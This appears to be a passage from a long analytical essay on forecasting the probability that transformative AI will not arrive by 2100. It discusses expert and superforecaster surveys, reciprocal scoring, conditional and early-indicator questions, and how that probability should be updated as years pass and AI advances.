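LEAP already has similar cases. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 met the 2030 forecast by solving five of them, two more than the four previous leading models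 had solved between them.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in expert working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by about 84% of the gain that the median expert expected by December. The rise was this fast partly because of when METR tested the new model, since the record jumps with such tests. The forecasts still look low, because seven months remained for further increases.

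### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast for 2100 can be scored before 2100 by comparing it with the forecasts of another group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. Someone who believes the other team is competent and hard-working should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best strategy is to forecast as accurately as she can. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions.

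An obvious weakness of the method is that forecasters can win by agreeing on a number that none of them has worked out carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all wrote 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two can match her answer only by doing it too.

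To test the method, the researchers recruited members of the public in June 2021 and randomly divided the 1,284 who passed their checks into three groups. All three groups forecast the same ten outcomes, on subjects such as covid cases, the weather and oil prices, which became known less than four weeks later. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its winners drawn by lottery.

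The people who predicted the panel were about as accurate as those who predicted reality. Their median error was −0.52, compared with −0.53 for the second group and −0.34 for the lottery group. These errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and more negative means more accurate. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one, the people who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those who predicted reality but still better than the lottery group.

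This is good evidence that the reward makes people try, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. The participants could look up last week's covid cases, and they were trying to match a panel that was good at short-term questions. No panel has a track record on questions that take 74 years to settle.

If the panel is biased, rewarding forecasters for matching another team's median spreads the bias. A forecaster who privately puts the probability of non-arrival at 5%, but expects the other team's median to be 20%, does best by reporting 20%. Karger and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect people with strong records to be biased. But the superforecasters in the XPT shared a bias on AI, and anyone who had noticed it in 2022 would have earned more by copying it than by correcting it.

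Private information causes a related problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that all of them miss it, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. This reasoning works for facts that outsiders could find, such as those in an untranslated news article. But an engineer who knows about an unpublished failure at an AI company can't expect any of 50 outsiders to discover it, so the scoring rewards her for leaving it out of her forecast.

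Friends on opposite teams can also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers try to prevent by keeping the teams anonymous.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, a sceptical forum post, says that one tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. That description nearly fits reciprocal scoring, except that its participants have a reason to think before they answer. Agreement between teams shows what careful people believe at the time, but it can't show that they are correct. The teams may also disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the XPT's debates left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before on threats to humanity.

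### Panels, conditions and early signs

LEAP's future panel will settle its AGI question by vote. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge can make almost any imprecise forecast checkable, though this is often prohibitively expensive. The judges' standards may also drift. LEAP guards against one kind of drift by comparing AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. It has less protection against changes in the panel itself, whose members in 2090 will have grown up with systems that nobody can now describe.

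A panel can declare non-arrival only in 2100, but forecasters could get a score sooner by predicting what an earlier panel will say. Suppose LEAP asks its panellists in 2035 for the probability of no AGI before 2100, and today's panellists forecast the median answer. They would get a score in nine years, based on the judgment of people who have seen nine more years of AI research. This method has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because the 2035 panel could be wrong and a forecaster who predicted its mistake would still score well.

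A forecaster can answer conditional questions by stating now how she would change her forecast in response to something that will be known soon. Suppose she gives non-arrival a 20% probability and sees an even chance that by 2030 AI systems will reliably complete software projects that take an expert a month. She would lower her forecast to 12% if they do and raise it to 28% if they don't. In 2030 everyone can see which figure she committed to. If a colleague's forecast would hardly change either way, his doubts must be based on something other than the length of the tasks that AI can do.

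The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach to study a disagreement about AI risk. It asked 22 people, some who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others who put it at 0.12%, to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The same method would suit forecasts that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100. It can show where forecasters disagree and whether they update as they said they would, but a forecaster who moves to 12% as promised may still be wrong to do so.

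Conditional answers are also easy to misread as statements about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments impose them when an epidemic is bad. An AI ban could mislead people in the same way. Imagine that AI in 2035 is equally likely to look close to transformative or far from it, and that a ban adds 15 points to the probability of non-arrival in either case:

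| In 2035, transformative AI looks | Chance of a ban | Non-arrival without a ban | Non-arrival with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Far away | 5% | 40% | 55% |

Averaged over both cases, the probability of non-arrival is 24% if there is a ban and 26% if there isn't. It is lower with a ban because most bans happen when AI is close, not because bans speed AI up. Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This avoids mixing the policy's effect with the circumstances that lead to it, but if the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody learns the answer, and the organisers have to use reciprocal scoring instead.

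Early indicators are the simplest substitute for the outcome in 2100, because rival views about 2100 usually imply different forecasts for the next few years, which can be scored sooner. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). As with the outcome in 2100, one result of an early indicator can therefore be much stronger evidence than the other.

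Indicators also cover only some of the obstacles. Chip prices, investment and test scores would show a stall in computing power within a few years. But if transformative AI requires an idea nobody has had yet, that might not show up until progress stopped, and a high score on a programming test doesn't help predict whether governments will agree on a ban in the 2040s. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposes tournaments with strict scoring for short-term questions and experimental methods for long-term debates.

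### Does short-term accuracy matter for 2100?

The XPT's experts were more accurate than its superforecasters on the AI questions that have been settled. Its AI experts put the probability that transformative AI will not arrive by 2100 at 13%, compared with the superforecasters' 25%. The experts' better record so far does not establish that 13% is the more accurate estimate.

Accuracy on short-term questions is some evidence of accuracy on long-term ones. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study who did well over 5 years also did well over 25. Tetlock and colleagues add that someone who gives a good record no weight must be certain that some break with the past has made it worthless. Short-term questions about AI also concern the same technology as the forecast for 2100. A person who thought in 2022 that AI was decades away from a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad probably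 had a mistaken picture of how AI improves, and probably used the same picture to forecast 2100.

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, so the most accurate quarter held no distinctive view for others to adopt. However, it tested estimates of risks to humanity, not of non-arrival. The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI partly because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The experts also expected cheaper hydrogen than the superforecasters did, which made their hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

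A forecaster can also predict the speed of AI progress correctly and still be wrong about 2100. The settled questions tested forecasts of how quickly language models would improve over three years. Much of the probability of non-arrival comes from bans, disasters and obstacles that nobody has encountered yet, and no forecaster has a track record of predicting those.

In practice the answer makes little difference to the figures that experts and superforecasters give. A reader who trusts the XPT's two groups equally gets 19% for non-arrival. If the short-term results lead her to trust the experts three times as much, she gets:

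0.75 × 13% + 0.25 × 25% = 16%

Even the inflated odds of 65 to 1 would only bring her down to 13%. In LEAP, both groups leave 20%, so it doesn't matter which group forecasts better. Similarly, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists and generalists disagreed about the risk of nuclear war in the next 10 years but gave almost identical probabilities for the next 100 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group was more skilled didn't help with the longer forecast.

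Weighting forecasters by their short-term accuracy changes the average more when their long-term forecasts are far apart. If one forecaster gives non-arrival 10% and another gives it 60%, giving the first three times as much weight lowers the average from 35% to 22.5%. That is reasonable if the second forecaster gave 60% because she expects AI progress to stall soon, since recent results are direct evidence against that. It is harder to justify if she expects governments to ban advanced AI and keep it banned, because her poor forecasts of AI's mathematics scores are hardly relevant to that.

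## How should the probability change as AI advances and years pass?

Each year without transformative AI should slightly raise the probability that it won't arrive by 2100, because fewer years remain for it to arrive. Progress in AI usually lowers that probability, but by less than one might expect, because some of the reasons it might not arrive don't depend on how capable AI is.

### Years that pass without arrival

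Someone who held all of LEAP's median forecasts would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, leaving a 20% chance that it does not. They would divide the 80% equally among four periods: up to 2039, 2040 to 2050, 2051 to 2065, and the rest of the century. If 2039 ended without AGI, their probability of non-arrival would rise from 20% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80 points).

| No AGI by | Probability of non-arrival | Average yearly chance of AGI until the next date |
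|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 20/100 = 20% | 1.6% |
| End of 2039 | 20/80 = 25% | 2.6% |
| End of 2050 | 20/60 = 33% | 2.7% |
| End of 2065 | 20/40 = 50% | 2.0% |

The wait until 2039 adds only 5 points, but the 15 years from 2050 to 2065 add 17.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same pattern in everyday searches. In their main example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. With n drawers, a starting probability L and i empty drawers so far, these two "hope functions" are:

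- letter somewhere in the desk: L(n − i) / (n − Li)
- letter in the next drawer: L / (n − Li)

People find this hard. Only 12 of 61 students saw that the first probability falls while the second rises, and none got every figure right. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" A forecaster makes the same mistake if they give AGI an 80% chance today of arriving by 2100 and still give it 80% in 2065 without any new reason.

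Falk and colleagues then described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to a new group of 54 students. This group did better, with a third getting the answer right. LEAP's forecast is like a desk with five drawers. Four open in turn as time passes, and the fifth, non-arrival, stays locked until 2100.

LEAP's four periods differ in length, so the chance of AGI in the next year doesn't keep rising, but peaks around mid-century and then falls. In some searches, a failed attempt doesn't rule out any option, so the chance of eventual success and the chance of success on the next try both fall from the start. For example, a man might try a bunch of eight keys in the dark, forgetting which ones he has tried. If he was 80% sure at first that the bunch included the right key, he should still be 58% sure after eight failures. Davidson's model is closer to this case, which helps explain why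 the probability it gives to AGI being impossible has grown so slowly since 1956.

The table simplifies a great deal by combining medians from different people and assuming that our forecaster learns nothing by 2039 except that no panel has declared AGI. It also assumes that she would know if AGI existed. If the panel had a 10% chance of missing an AGI that arrived by 2039, 2 of the first 20 points would remain, and the probability that AGI doesn't arrive would be 20/82, or 24%.

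People who expect AI soon must update faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, is one of the best-known of them. According to the *Broad Timelines* essay that Ord wrote for Forethought, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. Suppose someone with these figures keeps 5% for non-arrival by 2100:

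| Nothing by January of | Non-arrival, LEAP's medians | Non-arrival, short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 21% | 7% |
| 2033 | 22% | 14% |
| 2037 | 24% | 21% |

By 2037 the two forecasters would almost agree, although one began with four times the other's probability of non-arrival. (The LEAP column assumes that arrival is equally likely at any time before the end of 2039.)

### Evidence of progress

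Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100, then sees a run of impressive AI results. She judges these results three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2100 as if it won't. Her odds of non-arrival fall from 20:80 to 20:240, a probability of 7.7%.

That calculation treats all 20 points alike. Say that 12 of them stand for technical failure and 8 for a ban or a collapse. Good results are evidence that the technology works. They are no evidence against a ban, because a future in which governments later ban a working technology looks the same in 2026 as one in which they don't. So the results should be three times as likely in the ban and collapse futures too:

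| | Before | Weight after the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2100 | 80% | 80 × 3 = 240 | 87.0% |
| Technical failure | 12% | 12 × 1 = 12 | 4.3% |
| Ban or collapse | 8% | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8.7% |

The probability of non-arrival is now 13% instead of 7.7%. Bans and collapse make up two-thirds of it, whereas technical failure made up most of it before. Evidence of this kind can't push the total below 8/88, or 9.1%, however impressive the results become. Only arrival itself, or news about politics and disasters, could push it lower.

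Rapid progress might even make a ban more likely, because it makes the dangers easier to see and may put people out of work. Ord's essay describes a scenario with double-digit unemployment by 2035 and a public far more willing to regulate AI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, as Playtech reports, almost 40% of AI researchers already wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems, and 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

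To see how much this could matter, split the 8 points into 5 for a lasting ban and 3 for collapse. If the same progress doubles the chance of a ban, 5 points move from arrival to the ban, and the probability of non-arrival is:

(12 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 3) / 276 = 18.5%

The probability of non-arrival is back to almost 20%. If progress makes a lasting ban more than about 2.3 times as likely, the probability rises above 20%.

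There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Researchers who want a slowdown don't make the laws, and many of them may want one that lasts five years rather than seventy. AI progress also increases the profits that a ban would prevent and gives rival governments more reason to race. If AI advances quickly, governments also have less time to agree on a ban before transformative AI exists.

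### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

The most striking result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and no human fully understands it yet. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

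The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which Murphy and colleagues had recorded a median forecast of 60% by 2040. With a constant yearly chance over those 15 years, the chance for the first year would have been:

1 − 0.40^(1/15) = 5.9%

So if the proof counts, something happened within about a year that the median expert probably thought unlikely to happen so soon.

Forecasts of task length also look slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert expected METR's record 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Those forecasts imply that the record would double about every 23 months for the expert and every 13 months for the superforecaster, but it doubled during the survey.

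Other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, are quickly becoming too easy for AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most predicted slower progress than actually occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

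AI also seems to be doing more of AI research, which could speed up further progress. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers thought AI can already help build a better version of itself, which then continues the process with little human help. Another 21.4% expected this within two years. But these are opinions about a loosely defined ability, and they don't measure how much faster research has become.

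Kokotajlo's forecasts are slight evidence against a dramatic speed-up so far. A few years ago, his median date for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. His median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is now 2030. The targets differ a little, but Ord confirms that Kokotajlo's timelines have lengthened. Ord doubts that self-improvement will lead to an explosion, because faster research may run into problems that get harder just as quickly.

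AI systems remain unreliable on long tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours fails at one three-hour task in five. On a project of ten such tasks, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) if failures are independent and nobody corrects its mistakes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AI still lacked reliable memory, consistent reasoning and the ability to keep learning from experience, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He nevertheless expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away.

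The economic effects of AI were still modest when LEAP began. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times its share at the time, so that share was about 4% or 5%. AI also can't shorten every kind of work. Inc. Russia, a business news site, notes that researchers now have more AI-assisted results than they can easily check, and that AI can't shorten real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

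Unreliable agents and slow adoption in 2026 are strong evidence against transformative AI in 2028, but only weak evidence against it by 2100, because they are about as likely in a world where it arrives in 2050 as in one where it never arrives. AI's results in mathematics are better evidence about the long run, since they weaken the claim that today's methods can't produce deep new reasoning. But a computer can check a proof, so these results may not carry over to work without such a check. Ord's example of such work is running a café, where an AI learning by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

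A forecaster who starts from LEAP's 20% should adjust it only for news since the survey closed in May, because the panellists already knew about earlier progress. If she thinks this news is one and a half to two times as likely in futures where the technology works, and splits the 20% into 12 and 8 percentage points as before, her new probability is 15% to 17%.

### Dates have moved more than the residual

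Some forecasters have reacted to the same news by changing their dates. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the results of November 2026. The extra 15 points must come from later dates or from non-arrival. Suppose a forecaster with the same figures had given non-arrival by 2100 a 10% probability. If she reduces the probability of every later date and of non-arrival by the same proportion, non-arrival falls to 7%. If she takes the 15 points only from arrival in the 2030s, non-arrival stays at 10%.

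The superforecasters' answers show a similar pattern over a longer period. A straight line between the XPT forecasts that Hadshar reports for 2050 and 2100 crosses 50% in 2077. If the later part of the LEAP superforecasters' curve resembles the experts', it crosses 50% in the mid-2050s. The 50% date therefore moved roughly 20 years earlier, while the probability of non-arrival by 2100 fell by only 5 points.

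By the same method, the year by which the experts gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving moved only from about 2056 to 2057 or 2058. Their probability that it does not arrive by 2100 rose by 5 percentage points, probably because the two panels had different members.

The questions also differ. LEAP's standard for AGI is probably harder to meet than Bostrom's judgment that AGI exists, so the superforecasters may have become more confident than the 5-point change suggests. Wording can easily change forecasts by more than 5 points. The superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question imply about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, but they gave 13% in the follow-up survey, which defined AGI differently.

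LEAP offers a cleaner comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Yet about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The question doesn't cover 2100, but the answers show that AI progress raised the average forecast without changing most people's forecasts much.

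### Ord's broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their forecast over a wide range of dates, mainly because well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think that few of her equally informed colleagues see the matter more clearly than she does. Many of those colleagues also have wide forecasts. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord found that each forecast in a 2023 summary of leading forecasts took at least 50 years to rise from a 10% to a 90% chance of arrival.

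Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. In an interview that July, he still gave a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

One objection to broad forecasts is that they make it too easy never to change one's mind. A forecast that spans 2029 to 2126 is consistent with almost any news, and a forecaster can always cite the disagreement among experts as a reason not to update. Some of that disagreement is out of date. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved his dates later, while Ege Erdil, who expected transformative AI much later, has moved his earlier. If experts are converging, a forecast based on their disagreement should narrow too.

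Ord would presumably reply that a wide forecast still changes, but more slowly. If he leaves 12% for dates after 2100, and no transformative AI arrives in the next five years, that figure rises to 15%. If none has arrived by his median year, it rises to 24%. He also insists that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick whichever date they like. He compares AI to a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year, which a mayor can't ignore just because some experts expect no eruption.

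Whether breadth has become a refusal to update depends on what a forecaster does with the models she has mixed together. Suppose she gives equal weight to three. They give non-arrival 5%, 15% and 40%, so her average is 20%. They also give different chances, 80%, 50% and 20%, that AI will pass some demanding test by 2030. If AI passes, she should give more weight to the models that expected it:

- AI passes: the weights become 53%, 33% and 13%, and non-arrival falls to 13%.
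- AI fails: the weights become 13%, 33% and 53%, and non-arrival rises to 27%.

If she still says 20% in either case, because experts disagree, she has ignored the evidence.

### What to look for by 2030 and 2040

The most useful observations are those that would be much more likely with a particular obstacle than without it.

| Observation | Obstacle it bears on | Effect on the probability of non-arrival |
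|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI learns unfamiliar jobs from experience, including jobs where no computer can check the results | Technical failure | Lowers it a lot |
| By 2030, AI reliably completes software tasks that take an expert a month | Technical failure | Lowers it somewhat |
| By 2030, developers keep adding computing power but AI stops improving | Technical failure | Raises it |
| By 2030, the United States and China limit chip production and admit inspectors | Ban | Raises it |
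| By 2040, AI does nearly all AI research but progress is no faster | Technical failure | Raises it a lot |
| By 2040, a strict worldwide ban has lasted ten years and voters support it | Ban | Raises it a lot |
| By 2040, AI does most office work and economic growth has clearly sped up | Bottlenecks in the economy | Lowers it to almost nothing |

Higher scores on programming and mathematics tests would change the probability less, because most forecasters already expect them. A market crash would also change it less, unless investment then stayed low for decades.

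If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the probability that it won't arrive by 2100 should depend more on the reason for the delay than on the delay itself. On LEAP's medians, 60 percentage points would then remain for arrival by 2100, 12 for technical failure and 8 for a ban or collapse, so the probability of non-arrival would be 20/80, or 25%. Suppose AI has by then made no progress for ten years despite heavy spending, and that this is four times as likely if a technical obstacle will last until 2100 as it is if none will. The 12 points then count as 48, and the probability of non-arrival rises to 56/116, or 48%. If AI has instead improved every year and is only a few abilities short of AGI, and this is a quarter as likely with such an obstacle as without one, the 12 points count as 3, and the probability falls to 11/71, or 15%.
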